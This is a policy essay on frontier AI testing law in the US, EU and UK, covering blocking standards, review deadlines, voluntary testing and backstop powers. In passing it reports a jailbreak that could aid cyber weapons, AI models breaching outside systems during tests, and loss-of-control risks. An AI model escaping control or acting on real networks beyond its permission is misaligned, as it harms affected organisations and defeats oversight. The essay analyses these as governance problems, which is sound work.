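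The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model. They have 72 hours after they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days in Anthropic's framework. But if OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal had counted as loss of control, the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department. The bill's reporting rules don't require anyone to warn the owner of the system the model entered.

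In most of these laws and bills, an incident only produces more information. A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have Commerce notify congressional leaders after a serious incident, according to De Mooy. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce demand an extra assessment after an incident, but only from the largest developers. An incident trigger would protect people better if repeated failures led to a restriction, such as barring the developer from running the same kind of test until it had shown that it could contain the model.

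### Imminent harm and Anthropic's blocking standard

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to Commerce. Only Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. The draft would bar every other department and official from suspending a model.

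The draft's list of causes, as reported, leaves out chemical weapons, so the government could not block a model that gave workable instructions for a nerve agent, however many people were at risk. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. It also covers help with building a cyber weapon even when a human closely supervises the model, a case SB 53 does not clearly cover.

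The word "imminent" matters even more than the list of causes. Suppose testers showed that a model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed more than 50 people. That risk is five times the ceiling of 1 in 5,000 a year suggested earlier for the whole industry. But the chance of such an attack in the next 30 days would be only about 1 in 12,000, and a judge might well decide that this was not imminent. If Commerce applied every month and lost each time for the same reason, the public would bear the full yearly risk.

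The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words, but their meaning may be quite different. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large losses. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but does not require the disaster to be near. The model in the example could therefore qualify immediately if a 1 in 1,000 risk counts as material. A court might not accept this reading, because it makes the word "imminent" add little to the definition. It would be better for Congress to clarify the meaning before officials need the power.

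A good argument for a strict standard is that officials could easily misuse a power to block a product before it has hurt anyone, for instance against a company that had annoyed them. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A judge who demanded evidence of a specific danger would make such treatment harder. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, but it would also protect Anthropic's competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", although he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

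Anthropic's own framework of June offered policymakers a wider range of options. Under one of them, an agency could act if:

- a developer had not completed or published its required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do a proper job;
- the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

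The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Under this option, officials could sometimes act by showing that nobody had examined the model properly, which is much easier than proving that a disaster was close. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra might have met the condition about time, given Apollo's own doubts about what it could conclude. If the draft bill permits blocking only for imminent harm, as Politico's account suggests, it leaves out the most practical part of the framework.

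### When the authority misses its deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may release its model if the government does not finish its review by the deadline. This gives companies a date to plan around and stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But a dangerous model could reach the market because the NSA lacked the staff to review it in time.

The NSA's workload could be considerable. If developers released 12 covered models a year, the NSA would have one or two under review at any time, depending on whether it used the extension. If each model also had three substantial modifications a year, the NSA would have 48 reviews a year, with four to eight under way at once. Developers could make the queue longer by submitting several models together. Under a fairer rule, a model would be cleared automatically at the deadline only if an initial screening had found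 nothing serious. If the screening had found something serious, a named official would have to decide.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also expire. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

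If there is no decision by day 45, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary then can't issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force. A second provisional order would require materially different facts. The developer could then release the model even though nobody had shown it was safe. The time limits are a reasonable check on an emergency power, but a short extension for unfinished hearings would stop a clerical delay from deciding the outcome.

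Government delay could also hold up the rest of the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would not need a licensed verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on a client. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it took the full 180 days, outside verification would begin about 18 months after the bill became law at the earliest. If Commerce never licensed a verifier, the duty would never begin. Emergency orders would be available from the start, but there would not yet be any licensed verifiers, who are supposed to tell the Secretary about imminent risks.

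### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the usual American threshold. The developer earns $200 million a year from AI and spends $1.2 billion a year on research. Two weeks before the model's release in America and Europe, outside testers find that it can break into well-defended hospital networks without human help.

| Law or proposal | Does it cover the model? | What could happen before release |
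|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, because the model is above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission could investigate and seek limits, but might not finish in time |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Nothing |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, because the company earns too little | Nothing |
| American AI Security Act | That depends on the Commerce Department's rules | A review of 30 to 60 days |
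| Anthropic's draft | Yes, if it keeps the framework's coverage rules | Commerce could ask a judge to block the model, if the harm was imminent |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes, if the model could cause catastrophic harm | An audit, with no timetable yet |
| Executive Order 14409 | Possibly | A review, if the developer asked for one |

The computing threshold alone excludes this model from most of the American texts. The executive order has no such threshold, but Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that people familiar with the plans told Politico the White House's checks would cover only top-tier products and exempt cheaper software. If so, the order might not cover this model either.

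The American AI Security Act would do the most if its rules covered the model. A review that began on the day of the discovery would end 16 to 46 days after the planned release, and the developer would have to wait until then unless the NSA finished early. But the Act would have required the developer to submit the model sooner, so the NSA might have found the capability itself.

The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, partly to prevent a repeat of June's improvised suspension. But the bill does not count a model below 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, so this protection would not apply to it. The administration could still try to use export controls against such a model, and its smaller developer would have fewer safeguards against arbitrary treatment than OpenAI or Google.

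If the model had instead used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, with everything else the same, the FRONTIER Act would cover it, and the Secretary could suspend the release. But the Secretary might not know about the danger. A capability found in laboratory testing is not a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour rule would not apply. The developer could wait until the day of release to publish its risk assessment. It would have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from using its models internally, but normally only every three months. The developer would also be too small to need a licensed verifier. A verifier would have had a duty to report an imminent risk, which could have brought the finding to the Secretary in time.

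A power to stop a model is therefore of little use without a duty to report test results. In this case, a useful rule would require the developer to tell the authority within 72 hours that the model had crossed a published capability level, and then to hold the release for, say, 30 days. The launch would slip by about two weeks. The rule would still need a size threshold to determine who must run the tests, so that it didn't reward developers that don't test. The threshold could be fairly low, perhaps 10²⁵ operations, if the first round of testing was cheap and most models needed no further testing.

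Some dangerous models would still fall below any size threshold. An authority could catch some of them by examining small models after release and acting on warnings from outsiders, such as the EU's scientific panel. But it would be acting late, and if the developer had published the model's weights, a recall would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### Whether the proposals assume that voluntary testing has failed

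The bills that would make government testing compulsory are based on the premise that the voluntary system is inadequate. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Blumenthal said that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market. The duties in both bills would apply without an official finding that voluntary testing has failed, even if every developer were already cooperating fully.

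The FRONTIER Act assumes that companies' promises need legal force and outside checks. Its one regular review would be an annual report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, on whether there were enough licensed verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry. The report would help Congress judge the new system, but not whether the earlier voluntary one was good enough. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite the government's improvised action against Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, which shows that officials lacked a suitable power, regardless of how good the testing was.

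Executive Order 14409 relies instead on cooperation. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any regulation would have to come from Congress. The order's provisions on model testing do not specify how many refusals, unfixed problems or incidents would lead the president to ask Congress to legislate.

The EU comes closer to specifying how failure would be found, because its officials have to judge whether the code of practice is adequate. Anthropic's June framework also describes failures that an official could check, such as a missing evaluation or one done with too little access. Each of these failures concerns a single developer, but a government could count how many frontier releases had one in a year and review the whole voluntary system when the number passed a published limit.

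Legislators can decide that a risk is too serious to leave to companies' goodwill without first finding that voluntary testing has failed. They license nuclear plants, for example, without waiting to see how unlicensed ones perform. But a government that has promised to legislate only if voluntary testing falls short needs a way to judge whether it has, and it can't take one from any of these American bills.

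## How early to act, and what must be ready

A government could have a good way to judge whether voluntary testing has failed and still learn the answer too late to pass a law. Narayan has seemed less worried about this. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, March 2026) reported his view that AISI does not need more statutory powers and that the government can regulate quickly if things go wrong.

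### What Narayan told Parliament

Hersey's article combined two separate answers that Narayan gave to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February. According to the uncorrected transcript, he first said of the government's general approach that "where things are going wrong, we are able to move quickly in regulating", and gave online safety as his example. Several questions later, the MP Chi Onwurah asked whether AISI would get a statutory footing. Narayan praised its access to models and replied, "I have seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", but promised to keep the question under review.

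The policy of leaving AISI without powers depends on ministers being able to legislate quickly, although he did not draw that connection himself. If developers stop cooperating and AISI cannot compel them, only a new law can restore the testing, and it has to take effect in time.

Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen one that covered AI as a whole. His answer suggests that ministers might still have to find the gaps before they could draft a bill.

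### How long the Online Safety Act took

Narayan's own example, online safety, shows how slow British law can be. The Online Safety Act makes social media and search companies protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The government published its white paper on 8 April 2019, according to the Home Office's *Online Harms White Paper Factsheet* (2019). According to the UK government's *Online Safety Act* collection, the act received royal assent on 26 October 2023, its duties on illegal content applied from 17 March 2025, and its duties to protect children applied from 25 July 2025. The first of these duties took effect almost six years after the white paper. Carnegie UK, whose proposal for a duty of care the white paper adopted, starts its timeline earlier, with a green paper in October 2017. Four culture secretaries had worked on the policy by February 2020.

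Nearly three of the six years passed before there was a bill. Parliament then took 18 months to pass it, according to Higgins and Sumroy's *Online Safety Act passes into law but with phased entry into force*. After royal assent, companies had almost 17 months before the illegal content duties began, mostly because the regulator, Ofcom, had to write codes and guidance first. Ofcom's *Important dates for Online Safety compliance* still listed a July 2026 consultation on extra duties for services above certain thresholds.

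A law on frontier AI testing could be much quicker than the Online Safety Act, because it might cover a dozen developers instead of a large part of the internet and would avoid most of the arguments about free speech. Parliament has occasionally passed emergency laws within days, but a quick vote would not have shortened Ofcom's work after royal assent. Ordinary bills are also slow. MPs were already examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in committee on 10 February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1* (2026)), and it was still in the House of Lords in October.

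Ten days before Narayan gave his evidence, the government announced new powers over children's use of the internet so that it could act "within months, rather than waiting years for new primary legislation" (the UK government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026)). Ministers can therefore move quickly when Parliament has already given them the power, but they have no power to make developers submit frontier models for testing.

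### How far models could advance in the meantime

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In February, AISI estimated that this length on its own cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The roughly four-month figure comes from AISI's analysis of METR's software tasks, which gave 4.2 months, or 4 with Claude Mythos Preview included.

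The table compares those rates with a slower one of 8 months, AISI's estimate from November 2025. The table assumes that an emergency bill would take one year from the decision to legislate until developers had to comply.

| Delay | Months | Doublings, one every 4 months | Doublings, one every 4.7 months | Doublings, one every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency bill | 12 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
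| Online Safety Act, royal assent to illegal content duties | 16.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| White paper to royal assent | 54.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| White paper to illegal content duties | 71.3 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 8.9 |
| White paper to child safety duties | 75.5 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 9.4 |

If the length of tasks that AI models can manage doubled every four months, a model that could manage one-hour tasks when ministers decided to act would have successors managing eight-hour tasks when the emergency law took effect. Over the almost six years that the first Online Safety duties took, one hour would grow to about 230,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it shows only that a law made that slowly would regulate a technology its drafters had never seen.

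AISI lists several reasons to distrust the trend. It fitted the curve to a small number of models, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, with few human timings for those six. The strongest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could no longer measure those models well. Developers might also run short of money, chips or electricity, which would slow progress. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than AISI's estimates predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. An outside estimate by Lyptus Research is a little slower, with capabilities doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

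Task length also does not measure harm. A model that can work for eight hours is not eight times as dangerous as one that can work for one hour. AISI's narrow tasks do not show how a model would do against a well-defended company.

Even so, ministers can use the trend to work out when to start. If a law takes *T* months and the length of task that models can manage doubles every *d* months, ministers should start when that length reaches the dangerous level divided by 2^(*T*/*d*). Suppose testers judged a model dangerous once it could complete 40-hour attacks. For a bill that takes a year, ministers would have to start at 40 ÷ 8 = 5 hours if the doubling time were four months, or at about 14 hours if it were eight. If the bill took as long as the Online Safety Act, they would have to start when models could manage tasks of about half a second, or five minutes at the slower rate, which in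 practice is before anyone would have seen a reason to.

### When the risk justifies a law

Starting early means acting on weaker evidence, so ministers will sometimes pass a law that nobody needed. How sure they should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *C* be the cost of a needless law, and *L* the cost of having no law when voluntary testing fails. If the probability of such a failure is *p*, legislating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C* and staying voluntary has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Legislating is the cheaper choice when:

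*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If a needless law does 1 unit of harm and a missed failure of voluntary testing does 20, a minister should legislate once the chance of failure exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A minister who put that chance at 10% should therefore legislate, even while believing that voluntary testing would probably work.

That assumes the law would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the mistake of having no law costs 10, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Other assumptions move it further:

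| Cost of a needless law | Share of the 20-unit loss that the law prevents | Legislate if the probability of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 5% |
| 1 | half | 9% |
| 1 | a tenth | 33% |
| 5 | all | 20% |
| 5 | half | 33% |

A poorly aimed law therefore needs much stronger evidence than a well-aimed one. If the law could not reach the developer that caused most of the risk, as with the imaginary developer H earlier, the right response might be to design a better law.

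The numbers 1 and 20 are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the rule makes it easier to see where they disagree. A minister who accepts these numbers and refuses to legislate must believe that the chance of failure is below 5%, and others can ask why. The relevant chance is for the period after the law would take effect. If a bill would take a year to come into force, ministers should consider the models that will exist by then, which will probably be more capable than the ones AISI is testing now.

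Narayan has used similar reasoning himself. In July, the MP Charlie Maynard asked him about a government report on possible AI futures, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan called that scenario improbable but said he took it very seriously because its impact would be so high. The same reasoning applies to a law.

The rule compares acting now with not acting at all, but ministers can also wait for better evidence. Waiting is reasonable if the evidence will arrive before the starting point calculated above. After that, each month they wait is a month when dangerous models could be available without the law in place.

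### The case for staying voluntary

Narayan gave his fullest argument against compulsion on 8 July, in oral evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said he knew of no country outside the United States that had used the law to obtain models before release. Britain, he said, had obtained them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because AISI was good at testing. He asked why Britain should change a method that worked, though he did not rule out a statute.

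The argument is reasonable, but few governments had tried compulsion, so the lack of successful examples proves little. The European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August. Narayan also described Britain's access as "very tenuous". Eleven weeks later, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI.

Supporters of the voluntary system can also argue that it encourages closer cooperation. Developers may show AISI unfinished models and discuss flaws openly because AISI cannot fine them. If a law made every conversation potential evidence for a prosecution, their lawyers might limit cooperation to the legal minimum. This is a good reason to keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies and to leave joint research voluntary, but a weaker reason to have no legal minimum. Maynard told Narayan that AISI had produced only interim results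 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, but if the law had set a minimum testing time, AISI could have insisted on it.

Cooperation also depends on developers wanting the same level of safety as the public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that they may want less because they are racing for market share and a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets. A company worth £50 billion that risked causing £500 billion of damage would have no financial reason to worry about the last £450 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours compulsory insurance, but the point about assets does not depend on either.

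A voluntary system can also change faster than a statute. That is a good reason not to write particular tests or token budgets into an Act, but an Act could still impose a duty to submit models and leave those details to regulations and guidance. The flexibility of a voluntary system also lets developers and foreign governments withdraw.

Rules can favour large firms. Compliance costs of £5 million a year would take 5% of the income of a company earning £100 million, but only 0.05% for one earning £10 billion. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warns against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness" in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. This objection is strong against a law that makes every AI company pay for audits, but much weaker against one that covers only frontier developers and has AISI do the testing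 at public expense, since very few small companies train frontier models.

The hardest objection is that the leading developers are abroad. If Britain required developers to hand over models before release, one might stop selling there. British businesses would lose the product, AISI would lose its early view of the model, and foreign criminals could still use it against British targets. American developers have accepted binding duties in order to sell in the EU, but the EU is a bigger market and does not require them to hand over every model before release. Britain does have some influence, since many of the teams behind Google's Gemini work in London, as Narayan told the Joint Committee. That may help with Google, but less with OpenAI or Anthropic.

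This objection holds fully when American law forbids a developer to share a model, as it did in June. A British law could allow for this by accepting a full American test report, or by delaying the model's release in Britain until AISI had access. The delay would protect people in Britain from some misuse by British users but not from attacks launched elsewhere. Under the decision rule, the threat of withdrawal raises the cost of the law and lowers the share of harm it prevents. If the law prevented half the loss and its cost rose from 1 to 5, ministers would need to put the chance of failure above 33%, instead of 9%, to justify the law.

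Narayan also pointed out that anyone can download capable Chinese models and that Britain has no statutory control over them. He concluded that the country must make itself more resilient instead of relying on containment. He is right that no testing law could recall a downloaded model. But it makes sense to test as well, because resilience takes time to build, and testing the most advanced closed models gives hospitals and banks some warning before similar capabilities become freely available.

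Despite these objections, there is a good case for voluntary testing while developers cooperate fully, and for a narrow law if they stop. The objections do not justify putting off writing that law until full cooperation ends.

### Powers to pass in advance

A backstop power is a legal power that Parliament passes in advance and ministers use only if they find the voluntary system inadequate. Article 56(9) of the EU's AI Act worked this way for the code of practice. Preparing such a power costs much less than imposing duties, so it takes less evidence to justify. Suppose preparation costs 0.1 units and would let ministers prevent half of the 20-unit loss, and that without it any law would come too late to help. Preparation is then worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds 0.1/(0.1 + 10), or about 1%. Someone who put the chance of failure between 2% and 15% might hesitate over a full law,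 which has a threshold of 9%, but should prepare a backstop power immediately.

Britain already has a model in its powers over children's internet use. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which received royal assent at the end of April 2026, added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. Reed Smith's *UK Government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* explains that ministers can now restrict children's access to online services through regulations, without a new Act. After a consultation, they must use the power, reporting on progress in three months and making regulations within 12. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The government promised MPs a vote on the proposals.

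An equivalent for frontier AI could let ministers require testing before release and before wide internal use, once a published review had found the voluntary system inadequate. It would need a tighter timetable, because there could still be three doublings in a year.

Sobel and eleven other MPs from several parties have proposed a different sort of power, for emergencies. Their *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let the government give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the powers, and data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Operators could ask the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation.

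These checks are worth copying, but the power would come late, because a minister could act only after an AI system had helped to compromise an important network, and only if the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The power would not apply to an unreleased model that AISI had found dangerous, or to one that gave out a recipe for a pathogen without compromising any network. A British minister also could not switch off a data centre in Texas. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, on a similar proposal by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, reports the objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

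Broad powers are risky because ministers can use them to avoid scrutiny. Clement-Jones, who wants emergency shutdown powers, also tabled an amendment to stop ministers from using regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice under the same bill (UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee*). These aims are compatible, since a backstop for AI testing could be strong but narrow, with the Act itself limiting which models it covers, what ministers may demand and how long an order lasts.

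In October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and consider using the same bill to improve incident reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### Draft rules, trained staff and expiry dates

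A legal power saves little time if officials have not written the rules. Ofcom published its first codes on illegal content almost 14 months after the Online Safety Act received royal assent, and the duties began three months later. If the codes had been ready by royal assent, companies might have had to comply more than a year sooner. Ministers could publish draft AI testing regulations alongside the backstop bill, covering who must submit a model, how much time and computing power testers get, and which findings a developer must fix. Developers could then point out mistakes before anyone depended on the rules. AISI would need to update the technical parts at least twice a year.

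The government would also need people to apply the rules. AISI has testers, but no inspectors or lawyers experienced in enforcing a duty against a developer. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy network, so it would need to start preparing tests before a duty began. Officials should practise with a cooperative developer, including difficult steps such as receiving a model securely and deciding what to do if a test goes wrong.

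An interim order would cover the weeks before full regulations took effect. It could impose the 30-day hold suggested earlier if testers had reasonable grounds to think a model had crossed the published capability level. The developer could challenge the order in court immediately. To renew the order, officials would have to present their findings or explain what the developer had prevented them from learning.

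The reviews suggested earlier would need fixed and frequent dates. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between yearly reviews but less than threefold between six-monthly ones. The proposed 90-day review, followed by another 90 days for the prepared regulations, would take about six months. For the hypothetical danger level of 40 hours, ministers could then start when models reached about 14 hours, instead of the 5 hours that a one-year bill would require, and would have considerably more evidence by then.

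An expiry clause would limit the harm from passing a needless law. Suppose such a law would do 1 unit of harm over ten years. If it expired after two years unless Parliament renewed it, the harm would fall to 0.2. If a needed law would prevent half the loss, the threshold for passing the law would then fall from 9% to about 2%. This works only if Parliament renews the law when it is needed. The clause should therefore require a published review at least six months before expiry, so that protection does not lapse because ministers forgot or ran out of parliamentary time.

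## Who makes the decision

The people who know most about the voluntary system usually have a reason to want those reviews to reach a particular conclusion. AISI needs developers' goodwill, ministers want investment, and developers want to sell their models. No government will find a fully informed decision-maker with nothing at stake, but it can divide the work so that nobody makes the decision that their own interests would distort most.

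### Three separate jobs

Setting the acceptable-risk level means deciding how large a chance of mass deaths the public should bear in return for the benefits of frontier AI. Experts can explain what a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year would mean, but they have no special right to choose the level for everyone else. HSE's criterion for large accidents rests on a political judgement about what risk was acceptable at Canvey Island. A country needs to make this choice only every few years, so the process can be slow and public.

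Deciding whether the voluntary system has failed resembles an audit. The auditor compares figures on access, unfixed problems and incidents with existing criteria. This takes some knowledge of testing, but not the skill to break a model's safeguards. It matters more that the auditor neither gains nor loses by reporting failure.

Acting on one model often means deciding within days, on evidence that the developer disputes. Acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act are both seriously harmful. Whoever does this job needs technical staff on call and a procedure that is fair to the developer.

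In Britain today, developers in effect set the risk level and decide whether to release each model. Ministers have kept the power to decide whether the system has failed.

### Whether one body should do more than one job

Combining the jobs has practical advantages. Few people understand frontier models well enough to do this work, so several bodies would be hard to staff. Every handover between bodies also takes time and lets each body blame another. Regulators in other fields combine the jobs. HSE publishes criteria for tolerable risk and enforces safety law. The CPSC, the American consumer products agency, judges voluntary standards and writes the binding rules that replace them.

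A regulator that both sets the risk limit and judges whether developers meet it can loosen the limit to escape pressure over its judgments. Suppose it limits each developer to a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, then finds that a popular model carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. It can avoid a fight by deciding that 1 in 20,000 is tolerable. If only the legislature can change the limit, the developer has to ask for the change in public.

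A body that tests or restricts models also makes a poor judge of the whole system, because much of the evidence concerns its own work. An honest review of 2026 would have to cover AISI's July test runs, in which agents took action against real organisations, and AISI could hardly conduct that review itself. But an institute that would gain staff and legal powers from a finding of failure also has a reason to reach one. The CPSC's refusal to regulate bunk beds in 1989 suggests that an agency may prefer to call a voluntary standard adequate if it would otherwise have to write and defend the replacement.

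The audit is therefore the job most worth separating from the others. The same experts can advise on both the risk level and individual models, as long as the body that acts on models cannot change the risk level during a dispute.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

US officials can act on a model without published criteria, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

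The two sides disagreed about the facts, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

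Outsiders had little information about the order. The government did not publish it, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. When Bloomberg published the letter four days later, it cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence and did not mention the jailbreak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to this kind of remote use.

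In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that such a letter, unlike an export licence, did not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global (2026)). He said the order followed a risk evaluation, and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes these assessments. Transformer had reported that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have little effect on the decision. Nobody outside the government can tell which account is right without seeing the evaluation.

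The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong" (The Free Press Journal). If so, CAISI thought well of the old safeguards, which the order had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments.

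If Sacks was right about the flaw, a 90-minute deadline was reasonable, and a public explanation might have taught attackers how to exploit the flaw. This is a good argument for acting first and publishing reasons later. It does not explain why the government had no published criteria before it acted, or why Anthropic had to negotiate to get its models back instead of meeting a stated condition.

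The lack of criteria also made the motive hard to judge. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, so even a correct decision would have looked to many people like a punishment. The R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, described the order as the compulsory preclearance that Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. The order also cut off users in allied countries, as the University of Surrey points out, and they had no vote and no way to object.

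De Mooy distinguishes a governance process from a "reservation of discretion" and proposes rules that would turn that discretion into a process. A review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of five outcomes, from permission to restriction, with written reasons that the developer could challenge before another authority. If the reviewers stopped reporting on their work, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. The June order did cite a legal power, but the public record shows little else on this list.

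### What followed the Press Recognition Panel's reports

British press regulation has the opposite problem, because an independent body can report failure but do nothing about it. After a scandal over journalists hacking phones, the Leveson inquiry recommended that the press regulate itself through an independent body. A 2013 royal charter provided for the Press Recognition Panel, which started work in 2014. The Panel approves press regulators that meet 29 criteria, and publishers decide whether to join one. The Panel must also report on "any success or failure" of the system, and tell Parliament each year if the system does not cover all significant publishers.

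The charter protects the Panel well. The final draft, which Burrell reproduces in *Press regulation*, bars editors, publishers, MPs and ministers from the board and civil servants from the staff. An independent committee chose the first members. Politicians can change the charter only with two-thirds of the votes in each House of Parliament and in the Scottish Parliament.

The Panel had no power to make publishers join. Parliament had created an incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which would have made a publisher outside the system pay both sides' costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won (The Transparency Project). A minister only had to sign an order to bring section 40 into force, as the Panel's chair told Press Gazette, but no minister ever did.

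In 2016 the Press Recognition Panel's first annual report called for urgent action on section 40 (Inforrm's *Press Recognition Panel Report* (2016)). Later reports found that the system was failing because too few publishers had joined. In May 2024, just before a general election, Parliament repealed section 40 with the Labour opposition's support. The Panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025) concluded that the arrangements could not protect the public effectively, and that all the large national titles were still outside the system. Labour, by then in government, had no plans to bring section 40 back, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). Most major publishers had still not joined in June 2026 (Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026)).

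The Panel was not a neutral auditor. Its chair told Press Gazette that opposing section 40 would be inconsistent with its role, because the charter required it to support the system it was judging. Press freedom also gave ministers a reason to hold back that hardly applies to AI testing. *PRP Calls for State Press Regulation Unless Costs Sanctions Enforced*, from the industry's News Media Association, argued that section 40 would force newspapers into a state-recognised regulator, and many people who cared nothing for publishers' profits were worried about press freedom too.

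Even so, the case shows how easily a government can ignore a non-binding finding. Ministers never had to reject the Panel's conclusions, because they could achieve the same effect by not bringing section 40 into force. If the law had brought the section into force automatically six months after a finding of incomplete coverage, unless MPs voted against it, the government might still have won that vote, since Parliament did eventually repeal the section. But it would have had to defend its position publicly years earlier.

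A finding that voluntary AI testing had failed could work in the same way. Ministers would have to introduce the regulations they had already prepared or ask the legislature to vote to keep the voluntary system. An unelected auditor would have real influence over the timetable, but elected politicians would still make the final decision.

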